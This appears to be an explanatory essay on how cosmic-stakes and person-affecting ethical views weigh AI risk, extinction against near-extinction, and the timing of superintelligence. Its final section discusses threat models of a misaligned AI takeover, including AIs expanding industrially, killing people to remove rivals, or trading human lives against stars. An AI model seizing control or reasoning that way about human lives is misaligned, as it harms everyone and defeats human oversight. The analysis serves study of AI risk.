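# Where cosmic-stakes and person-affecting views disagree about AI development

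## Two ways of counting what is at stake

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. People who argue about whether they should, and how fast, disagree about facts, such as how likely such a system is to kill everyone, how soon it could arrive, and how much it could do for medicine. They also disagree about whose lives should count, and this ethical disagreement accounts for much of the conflicting advice.

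On the cosmic-stakes view, the whole possible future of intelligent life matters most, including people who may never exist. Philosophers call the general form of this view impersonal, because a good life adds the same value no matter who lives it or when. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The strictest form, the existing-people view, counts only people alive now. Both positions come from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that change how many people will live and who they will be.

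In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case on which the two views disagree. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. On the existing-people view, it is hard to fault this choice, since everyone alive got a much longer life and nobody else ever existed to lose anything. On the cosmic-stakes view, the choice is a disaster, because one generation gained centuries of life and all the generations that would have followed never exist. Parfit notes that some pessimists would not mind this ending, since they think most lives hold too much suffering to inflict on a child. He replies that our successors would be able to prevent most of that suffering.

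### The size of the possible future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on the cosmic-stakes view. It estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17 or fewer. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives about 10^38 simulated human minds, so each century of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits roughly 10^38 lives, or 10^29 per second.

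Someone who doubts that a computer could host a person can use Bostrom's second estimate. If an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives a much larger figure of 10^58 emulated human lives, but that total covers everything humanity could ever reach rather than one century in one supercluster. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge, and the argument does still hold if they are many orders of magnitude smaller.

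The argument also needs moral premises. The future lives have to be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption about any civilisation able to settle other stars. A good life must not count for less just because many other people are also happy, or because it comes later. He thinks the last two conditions can be relaxed slightly without changing the result, but a steep enough discount on the distant future reduces the 10^38 to almost nothing.

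Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, even though each second of delay loses trillions of lives by this count. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades, so delay loses only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. He estimates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years".

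He does not spell out the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1 per cent of that value. Raising humanity's chance of reaching that future from 99 to 100 per cent would exactly offset the loss. If the chance starts lower, an increase of one percentage point offsets a longer delay. Going from 50 to 51 per cent, for example, would offset a delay of nearly 20 million years.

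The figure holds only if waiting is itself safe. Humanity also faces a background extinction risk, the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence destroys it. If that chance were one in a thousand, ten years of waiting would cancel the whole percentage point of risk reduction. So a believer in cosmic stakes can still object to a long delay, almost entirely because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime rather than because the stars' energy is going unused.

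Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" in 2003 for the value lost by delaying expansion, but many later writers use it for the value lost through extinction, which by his own argument is far greater. The effective-altruism reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out this shift and mentions "astronomical stakes" as a better name for the general idea.

Other philosophers have built a broader position on similar grounds, now called longtermism. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that what matters most, in expectation, is the path our descendants follow over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) compares humanity's story to a novel of which we are still on the first page. Longtermists think we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well, which survival alone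 does not guarantee. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, defines an existential risk as one that would stop humanity from realising the value it could gain from the cosmos. By this definition, extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but so would a future in which people survive and reach the stars but make nothing good of them.

### What follows for people already alive

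The last part of the 2003 paper contains most of the disagreement that later writers have had about AI. Bostrom supposes there that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to those people, and the 10^38 people who never get to live are not part of the loss.

Bostrom argues that what someone with a person-affecting view should do depends on whether anyone now alive could live to see the cosmic future. If nobody could, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. He puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be one very important cause among several, and whether a person should work on it would depend on where they can do the most good.

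Suppose medicine learns to halt and reverse ageing, or technology advances abruptly, in time for some people alive today to benefit. Bostrom thinks technological forecasts have too poor a record for anyone to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. Those people might gain billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. They would lose that prospect if humanity went extinct, so safety matters a great deal, but they would also lose it if they died of old age first. Someone who cares about the total should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, but someone who cares about the living has to weigh the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe against the near-certainty that people will die while they wait.

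The weight of the second consideration depends on how much a very long life is worth to the person living it. Bostrom concedes that extra money soon stops making people much happier, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But he argues that future technology may offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, and that nobody has shown that extra healthy years must lose their value. In a later talk, he partly concedes the point, saying that ordinary people probably do not value a billion years of life a million times more than a hundred. If their preferences set the standard, the benefit of a very long life is far from astronomical. Speed and safety would still conflict, because people who die before the benefit arrives would miss something large, even if it were only a few extra centuries of good health.

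In the 2014 book, Bostrom stated the conclusion more bluntly, under the heading "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". He reasoned that by default almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. *Superintelligence 27*, another post from the same reading group, explains that advanced technology might save them. The post also reports Bostrom's view that faster computer hardware looks bad on balance from the impersonal perspective, mainly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding. However, people who hope to live to see superintelligence have a reason to welcome faster hardware.

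Bostrom set out both positions in the same year. In his talk that July, he reasoned as a utilitarian who wants to minimise existential risk, and said he would like AI to arrive a little more slowly than it probably would by default. In the book, he granted that people concerned with those already alive had grounds to want it faster.

*Superintelligence 27* adds the qualification that once society has a reasonable chance of greatly extending life without superintelligence, people with a person-affecting view should start to fear extinction again, because they would have much more to lose. A person with 40 years left can rationally take gambles that a person expecting several centuries should refuse. The preference for speed therefore depends on the bleak outlook for everyone now alive if superintelligence never comes, and it would weaken if ordinary medicine improved that outlook.

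In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) discusses the stakes for existing people at length and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. The texts do not suggest that he has changed his mind since making the cosmic argument about 10^38 lives. He had already described the same trade-off between ageing and catastrophe in 2003, in the paper that made that argument famous.

### Versions of the person-affecting view

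"Person-affecting" covers several positions, and they do not all give the same advice about AI.

The existing-people view is the simplest. Under it, a child born next year counts only through the hopes and fears of people already alive. Many people find that too harsh, and a natural fix is to include everyone who will exist whatever we choose, which is how Bostrom's 2014 book defined the person-affecting perspective. For a decision about AI, this definition seems at first to include billions of future people.

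If governments halted the training of the largest AI models for five years, they would change which people are later born. An engineer who would have moved to a new laboratory would stay in her home town and marry someone else. Even couples the halt didn't directly affect would go to bed at a different hour, because the news was different or one of them worked late, so a different sperm would fertilise the egg and a different child would be born. These small changes would spread through jobs, prices and travel until, after some decades, hardly any child born after the halt would also have been born without it.

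Suppose that the halt was a mistake, and that people born in 2080 are poorer and sicker than the people who would otherwise have been born that year. As long as their lives are worth living, the halt has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit named this the non-identity problem. It is awkward for any person-affecting view, since most people feel that the halt was bad, even though it was bad for nobody.

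It also makes the repaired version almost the same as the original. Bostrom argues in a footnote to the 2003 paper that any action with a significant effect on the future will very probably change which people come into existence, so it typically makes no future people better or worse off. He makes an exception for foetuses and fertilised eggs, whose identities are already settled. For a decision as large as whether to build superintelligence, "everyone who will exist anyway" means the living plus the small group about to be born. This is a fair reason for the recent literature to count only existing people.

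Another version starts from two common judgements about having children. Most people think a couple has no duty to conceive a child merely because the child would be happy. Most also think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to suffer terribly and then die. Philosophers call this the asymmetry: there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones.

Suppose superintelligence leads to a future with a trillion happy lives and a million wretched ones. On the cosmic-stakes view, this is a very good outcome. Under the simplest form of the asymmetry, the happy lives add no value and the wretched ones count against the future, so a person who accepts it has a moral reason to prefer that this future not happen. A softer form lets happy lives offset wretched ones but never make the total positive. Under either form, someone who accepts the asymmetry will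 worry more about a bad future than an empty one. They also will not automatically agree with the existing-people view on speed, because launching superintelligence hastily could cause misery on an enormous scale.

Supporters of wide versions agree that outcomes are good or bad because of how they affect people, but they think bringing someone into a good life benefits that person, even though she would not have been worse off otherwise. This deals with the non-identity problem. In the case of the five-year halt, the other people who could have been born in 2080 would have received a greater benefit. But it also makes nearly all the cosmic numbers count again, since each of the 10^38 possible lives is a possible benefit to someone.

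Possible future people can outweigh the living even if each of them counts for much less. If each of the 10^23 biological humans in Bostrom's smaller estimate counted for only a millionth of a person alive today, together they would count for as much as 10^17 present people, more than ten million times the population of the Earth. The living would have the larger share of the total only if the chance of reaching such a future were tiny. In practice, then, a wide person-affecting view comes close to the cosmic-stakes view, and the sharp disagreements about AI are with people who give merely possible happy lives no weight or almost none.

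Many people are drawn to both views and would rather not choose between them. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how probable one thinks it is, and then doing whatever the delegates would agree on. This appeals to someone torn between the two views because votes are allotted by probability, so a theory does not always win merely because it assigns larger numbers to what is at stake.

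### Where the two views agree

Human extinction is a disaster on both views, and for some decisions that is enough to make them agree. Suppose a launch of superintelligence tomorrow were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, and ten more years of research would reduce the risk to 50 per cent. Waiting is an easy choice on the cosmic-stakes view and nearly as easy on the existing-people view. At today's death rates, fewer than one in ten people now alive would die during the decade, so their average chance of surviving the launch would rise from 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Even in Bostrom's 2026 model, where an early launch is often best, it is best never to launch if the risk is extreme and safety research is making no progress.

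How much the views differ in practice therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is, and informed people's estimates vary enormously. The philosopher Torres reports that Toby Ord gives about a 1-in-10 chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, while Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95 per cent. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate, and thinks further work could lower the risk, has little need to settle the population ethics first. If the risk is nearer to Ord's figure, the two views can lead to opposite recommendations.

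Over that middle range the views conflict on seven practical decisions. The first is which catastrophes to prioritize preventing, where Parfit's comparison of near-total with total extinction has shaped most later argument. The second is how to rate an AI takeover, the permanent loss of human control over the future, if it leaves survivors. The third is how much risk to accept for cures and longer lives. The fourth is when to launch, and the fifth is whether to pause before then, for how long and on whose authority. The sixth is how much governments and companies should spend on making the technology safer. The seventh is whose wishes should decide, since the old, the sick, the young and the comfortable stand to gain and lose different things.

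## Extinction or near-extinction: which catastrophe to prevent first

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that peace is the best and extinction the worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the war with survivors or the one between that war and extinction. He thought most people would choose the first, but he believed the second was "very much greater".

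A catastrophe that killed 99% of today's population of about 8.2 billion would kill roughly 8.1 billion people, and extinction would kill another 82 million. Someone who counts only existing people will therefore consider the first loss about 99 times as large as the second. They can still consider the second loss serious, since 82 million is about as many people as died in the Second World War.

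Parfit came to the opposite view by considering the future that survivors make possible. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second. Most of that history could still happen after a war that left survivors.

Parfit noticed that two groups with very different values would accept his ranking. Classical utilitarians would accept it because extinction destroys nearly all the happiness there could ever be. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would accept it because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. Parfit's favourite example was his own subject, ethics. He thought that many people had studied non-religious ethics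 systematically only since about 1960, so this work might have barely started.

The ranking also depends on weaker assumptions than Bostrom's astronomical totals do. Earlier in the book, Parfit considers the view that in any one period, extra happy lives stop adding value once the population is large enough. On that view, trillions of people spread across a galaxy might be no better than ten billion on one planet. But a billion years of life on that planet would still be far better than a century of it, because the limit applies to each period separately. So someone could deny that most of the 10^38 lives per century add value and still agree with Parfit about the second gap.

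Parfit rejected this cap because it gives absurd results if suffering has no matching limit. A vast population in which one person in every ten billion has a wretched life would then be very bad if everyone lived in the same century, but very good if the same people were spread across many centuries. Parfit admitted in his concluding chapter that he had not found a theory of future people that avoided all such problems. His claim about extinction is a judgement that several incomplete theories support.

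The relative size of the two gaps determines how to weigh one risk against the other. If the second gap is *g* times as large as the first, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth as much as removing 1 + *g* points of near-extinction risk. On the existing-people view, *g* is about 0.01 in the nuclear case, so removing a point of either risk is worth almost the same. If *g* is a million, a government should worry about near-extinction almost entirely because of its effect on the chance of extinction.

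### What most people think

Parfit offered no data for his guess about public opinion. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested it, replacing his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowering the death toll in the non-extinction case from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

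In a British sample of 1,251 people, 257 saw this plain version. Of these, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of the 213 thought the second gap was larger. The others each saw one of four variants. One replaced the human victims with zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, but none after extinction. The last described a very good future, without war, crime or depression, that humanity would reach even after the 80 per cent catastrophe.

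Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain and very-good-future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of those who gave the expected ranking who judged the second gap larger.

| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
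| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit guessed correctly about most people. But the reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with him, though it presumably told participants nothing new. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people asked the plain question picture the victims and neglect what would come afterwards. The zebra result fits this explanation, since most people feel less for individual zebras and may find it easier to think about the species. The sterility result is weaker evidence, because its difference from the plain version fell just short of statistical significance in the US sample.

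The 77 per cent does not show that the public, on reflection, supports the cosmic-stakes view. Participants in that version were told that humanity would recover and that the future would be wonderful, but people choosing between real policies have to guess at both. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by the same team, the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. The average answer was also close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the question that most sharply divides the two views. About a quarter of the British participants who read about the wonderful future still thought the first gap was larger, and they probably had not overlooked what extinction would forfeit, since they had just read about it.

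People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection chose the second gap more often. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's answer. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways, including what they have read.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how preventing extinction should rank against other goals. In the United States and China, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. When asked about extinction in isolation, 63 per cent of one US sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments. But when another 251 Americans ranked reducing the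 risk against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Among Americans in the first sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent, and the median threshold for making its prevention the top priority was 30 per cent. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not make participants favour extinction prevention over other issues any more than before. A short course in expected-value reasoning did not change their priorities either.

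These results make it less likely that the public would adopt Parfit's ranking if shown the multiplication behind it. They do not contradict the earlier experiment, because Coleman and colleagues did not ask participants to compare extinction with near-extinction, a comparison they recommend for future work. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for why extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first is closer to Parfit's concern for science and art than to a concern for the total number of happy lives.

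### Why it might matter that someone survives

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time, and asks what exactly extinction adds. The main difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them. Philosophers disagree about whether and why that matters.

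Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death in the process. On further-loss views, being extinct is an additional loss. If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week, then on an equivalence view it would get steadily worse until the last person died, after which it could not get any worse. On a further-loss view, its badness would jump at the last death, and on Parfit's version that jump would be far bigger than all the increase before it.

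The two kinds of view disagree most clearly when nobody dies early, as in Parfit's case of people who choose to live for a thousand years and have no children. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened to them. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. A few philosophers, by contrast, think an empty world would be an improvement, though nearly all of them reject killing anyone to bring it about.

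Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still thinks extinction could be worse than its death toll suggests. In ordinary disasters, people comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world. In this one that would be false, and knowing that everyone they love is about to disappear could cause people despair that no smaller catastrophe would. So even on the existing-people view, there is a reason to treat the last deaths as special, but only if people know what is happening, which they would not if an AI attack killed everyone in their sleep.

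In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in one sense, because the imminent end of the human race would do more than our own deaths to undermine our ability to care about anything else. He does not deny that people are terrified of dying. But a researcher might keep working on a cancer treatment that will arrive after her death, and she would probably stop if nobody would be left to receive it. Someone with an existing-people view can accept this argument because the damage is to lives going on now, though the argument mostly supports preventing an extinction that people can see coming.

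The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She concludes that if a principle allowing extinction had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong. A war or an AI disaster that killed everyone would clearly be wrong because of what it would do to its victims. But on this account, the people who never get to live add nothing to the wrong, so the second gap, between near-extinction and extinction, stays small. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, she complains that philosophers use that word in many different ways. This ambiguity becomes serious when AI systems might count as our successors.

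In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. On this view, the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. Other philosophers compare his idea to how people value natural wonders and great works of art. Someone who loves a cathedral wants it to stay standing, but does not feel obliged to build as many cathedrals as possible.

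For Frick, extinction involves a further loss that does not grow with the number of stars people might settle. Humanity still exists after a war that kills 99 per cent of people, so this loss occurs only in Parfit's second gap, between that war and extinction. But the idea of final value does not determine how to weigh humanity's existence against 8 billion deaths, so a person could accept Frick's argument and consider either gap the greater.

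Handfield argues that the main reasons to keep the species going will be partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons are liable to reverse over time, until they favour ending the species sooner. If he is right, the second gap, between near-extinction and extinction, could shrink or even change sign for someone who counts all lives equally, because Parfit's ranking assumes that the long future would be good on balance.

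### Two ways to spend the same money

An invented example, with invented risk figures, shows how these differences affect AI policy. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A would cut one percentage point from the risk of an AI disaster that would kill all 8.2 billion people. Programme B would cut two percentage points from the risk that terrorists use AI to help create a pandemic that would kill 90 per cent of people.

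Programme A saves 1 per cent of 8.2 billion people in expectation, which is 82 million. Programme B saves 2 per cent of 7.38 billion, or about 148 million. On the existing-people view, B is better unless a death in the extinction is more than 1.8 times as bad as a death in the pandemic. The despair that Torres describes might make it somewhat worse, but the pandemic's 820 million survivors would also suffer grief and hardship.

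On the cosmic-stakes view, the choice also depends on *q*, the share of humanity's expected future that the pandemic would destroy, whether it eventually led to extinction, left people unable to rebuild, or left them with a much worse civilisation. Programme A protects 1 per cent of the future, and B protects 2*q* per cent, so A is better whenever *q* is below one half. If *q* is 10 per cent, A protects five times as much of the future as B, although B saves 66 million more people alive today.

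One might suspect that this result depends on settling other galaxies, but it needs much less. Let *F* be the value of the future, measured in present lives. Programme A wins when:

82 million + 0.01*F* > 148 million + 0.02*qF*

If the survivors would lose none of the future (*q* is zero), *F* must exceed about 6.6 billion lives. The threshold rises to 8.2 billion if *q* is 10 per cent and to about 33 billion if *q* is 40 per cent. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, even 33 billion people would be born in about 250 years. If the future were that short, *q* would be large, because the births lost during the recovery would be a big part of it. But someone who expects humanity to last several thousand more years on Earth, and who gives those people full weight, already has enough future lives at stake to prefer A.

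We can use the same inequality to test Frick's idea by letting *F* stand for the value of humanity's continued existence. Suppose the survivors would certainly recover. A person who gives no weight to extra happy lives should then choose A only if she thinks humanity's existence is worth more than about 6.6 billion individual lives, or four-fifths of everyone alive. Some people would say it is, but many who value humanity somewhat as they value great art would probably hesitate to let an extra 66 million people die, in expectation, to protect it.

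On the existing-people view, programme B is better if it removes more than about 1.1 points of pandemic risk for every point of extinction risk that programme A removes. On the cosmic-stakes view, B has to remove more than 1/*q* points, which is two points if *q* is one half, ten if *q* is 10 per cent, and a hundred if *q* is 1 per cent. The views therefore disagree only when B removes between about 1.1 and 1/*q* points for every point A removes, a range that is very wide if *q* is small.

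### Whether the survivors would recover

Parfit's ranking also depends on *q*. If a war with survivors would destroy a share *q* of the future, the first gap includes that share and the second includes only the rest. Leaving aside the deaths of existing people, the second gap is (1 − *q*)/*q* times as large as the first. It is 99 times as large if *q* is 1 per cent, nine times as large if *q* is 10 per cent, and the same size if *q* is one half. So anyone who calls the second gap "very much greater" has to be fairly confident that a small remnant of humanity would recover.

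No recorded disaster has killed anything like 90 per cent of people everywhere at once, so the evidence about recovery is indirect. The number of survivors is somewhat reassuring. A pandemic that killed 90 per cent would leave 820 million people, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. If their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would return to 8.2 billion in about 230 years. After Parfit's 99 per cent war, 82 million survivors would need about 460 years at the same rate, and even that delay is tiny compared with a billion years.

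Past disasters offer partial comparisons. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population took well over a century to recover, but states, towns and universities carried on. Parts of the Americas lost as much as 90 per cent of their people in the century or so after 1492. Many of those societies never regained their independence, but European colonists were conquering them at the same time, so we can infer little from their fate about how survivors would do if every country had suffered equally.

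It also matters whether survivors could rebuild lost technology. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which suggests that survivors would reinvent it. Industrialisation is more worrying because it began once and spread, so nobody knows whether it was likely. Earlier generations have also burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. But survivors would inherit scrap metal, improved crops and libraries, and would know that an industrial economy is possible.

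Even if the population fully recovered, humanity's prospects might remain worse than before. A second disaster could strike before civilisation had recovered from the first. This danger would be especially serious after an AI-aided pandemic, because the knowledge needed to design the disease might survive. A brutal dictatorship could also take control during the collapse and keep it. For longtermists such as Beckstead, that could be nearly as great a loss as extinction.

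The death toll is uncertain as well. Experts might expect a designed disease to kill 90 per cent of people when it actually has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. In that case, *q* is at least 10 per cent, even before counting the chance that survivors fail to rebuild.

None of this gives a precise value for *q*. With 820 million people left, a value above one half looks hard to defend, so someone with a cosmic-stakes view should probably choose programme A. A value of 10 or 20 per cent is much easier to defend, and it would make a pandemic that killed 90 per cent of people one of the worst things that could happen on that view too. The estimate should also rise steeply with the death toll, which is presumably why Schubert and colleagues used 80 per cent in their question instead of Parfit's 99.

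### The charge of making light of other disasters

Torres objects that the cosmic-stakes view treats disasters that leave survivors as minor. If extinction would mean losing 10^58 possible lives, a catastrophe that killed 7 billion people and left the rest to rebuild would hardly affect the total. Torres also argues that people already find it hard to feel the scale of such losses. They feel the difference between three murders and four, but not the difference one more death makes in a war that has killed two million. Torres suggests breaking large numbers up, for instance by writing out a million deaths as a hundred thousand deaths ten times over.

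Defenders reply that calling one catastrophe worse than another does not make the lesser one less terrible. Parfit thought that a war killing 99 per cent of people would be worse than peace, and his argument does not require anyone to care less about its victims. Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matthew Wage called the painful deaths of billions one very bad thing about extinction, though far from the worst.

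This answers the accusation of callousness, but Torres's point still matters when money is limited. Suppose that *q* is only 1 per cent, and that programme B would now remove fifty points of pandemic risk. B would save 3.7 billion people in expectation, against 82 million for programme A. Someone guided only by the cosmic-stakes view should still choose A, because fifty points of pandemic risk carry an expected loss of only half a per cent of the future. Many people will find that choice unacceptable, even if the person making it feels great sympathy for the victims.

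A better reply is that *q* is unlikely to be so low. If *q* were 10 per cent, the enlarged programme B would protect five times as much of the future as A, and both views would favour it. Much of the work against pandemics would also lower the chance of one that kills everyone. In practice, then, people with a cosmic-stakes view have strong reasons to care about disasters that leave survivors. But on this reply, the case for saving billions of people depends on a forecast about their descendants. If new evidence showed that survivors would almost certainly rebuild, the case would weaken, even though just as many people would die.

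Someone who finds that unacceptable can keep the cosmic-stakes view without letting it decide everything. In Bostrom's proposed moral parliament, delegates for the existing-people view would have little reason to fight over the original programme B, which beats A by 66 million expected lives. They would fight much harder for the version that saves 3.7 billion. Delegates for the cosmic-stakes view might concede that vote in return for support on other extinction risks.

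## An AI takeover that spares people, or AI successors that replace them

People who survived a pandemic could rebuild, and their descendants might have nearly all of the future they would have had without it. After an AI takeover, people might live comfortably on Earth for centuries while AI systems decide what happens everywhere else. That means *q*, the share of humanity's expected future that the catastrophe destroys, could be close to 1 even if nobody dies.

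The two views can therefore rate a takeover in opposite ways. On the cosmic-stakes view, a takeover that kills no one is still almost as bad as extinction, unless the AIs have valuable lives. On the existing-people view, how bad a takeover is depends on what happens to the 8.2 billion people now alive, who could gain if the AIs cured their diseases. So to judge a takeover, we need to know how many people it would kill and what the AIs would do with the universe afterwards.

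### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Bostrom reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. Soares gave a short version of the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He supposes that an AI is indifferent to people. Living things contain energy that it could use, and the sun contains far more. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze. People would also be a danger to it, because having built one superintelligence, they could build another that might be a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to watch them all forever.

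Some people hope that an AI would keep humans around because we are useful, as farmers keep cows. Soares answers that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them. An AI could turn our atoms into something more useful than we are, so it would have to care about us in particular to keep us around. He thinks getting it to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI.

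Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the post that billions of deaths are "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". His main point is that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's industrial expansion by about a month, and that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that on many minor goals, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A very faint preference for keeping people alive, or for getting rid of them, could therefore determine what an AI does.

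Christiano thinks people are more likely to die because AIs are in conflict. If several AIs are fighting, one that expands a few days faster might win a much larger share of everything, so each would have a strong reason not to slow down for our sake. A weaker AI might kill many people during the takeover because it had no safer way to control them. Bostrom also cites Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the Basic AI Risk Case* (2022), which questions earlier steps in the argument. Grace suggests that slightly wrong values need not be catastrophic, and that many goals would give an AI little reason to seize the world.

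Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. The table shows how he divides the risk.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Expected share of people killed |
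| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | 15% | About 30% |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | Small (an 8% chance of many deaths) |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% |

To estimate the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as aliens they meet later. He sees about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other, or never get round to acting on it. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive is present and sufficient. After some adjustments,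 mostly for AIs that care a good deal about people, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at 25 per cent.

His broad definition of death includes copying people's minds into computers against their will and changing people so much that they effectively become someone else. Survivors might not have anything like their present lives, because he counts uploads that people are happy with on reflection as survival, along with life in a shelter after the AIs have boiled the oceans.

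Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and the answer depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using the reader's estimate, the same multiplication gives people at most a 12 per cent chance of surviving the expansion because of slight concern.

Whether an AI spares people also depends on how slight its concern for them is. Suppose, adapting the same reader's example, that an AI counts each human death as a loss of one unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Sparing people means giving up a billionth of the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which is 10,000 stars or 10 million units. Killing all 8.2 billion people would be a loss of 8.2 billion units, so it spares them. If it cared a thousandth as much about each person, killing everyone would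 be a loss of only 8.2 million units, so it would kill them.

Nobody can measure such preferences in an AI that does not yet exist, so it is hard to be confident of either survival or extinction. In his reply to Christiano, Soares said he was not arguing with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He said he had not thought much about it, because it mattered little compared with what happens to the rest of the universe.

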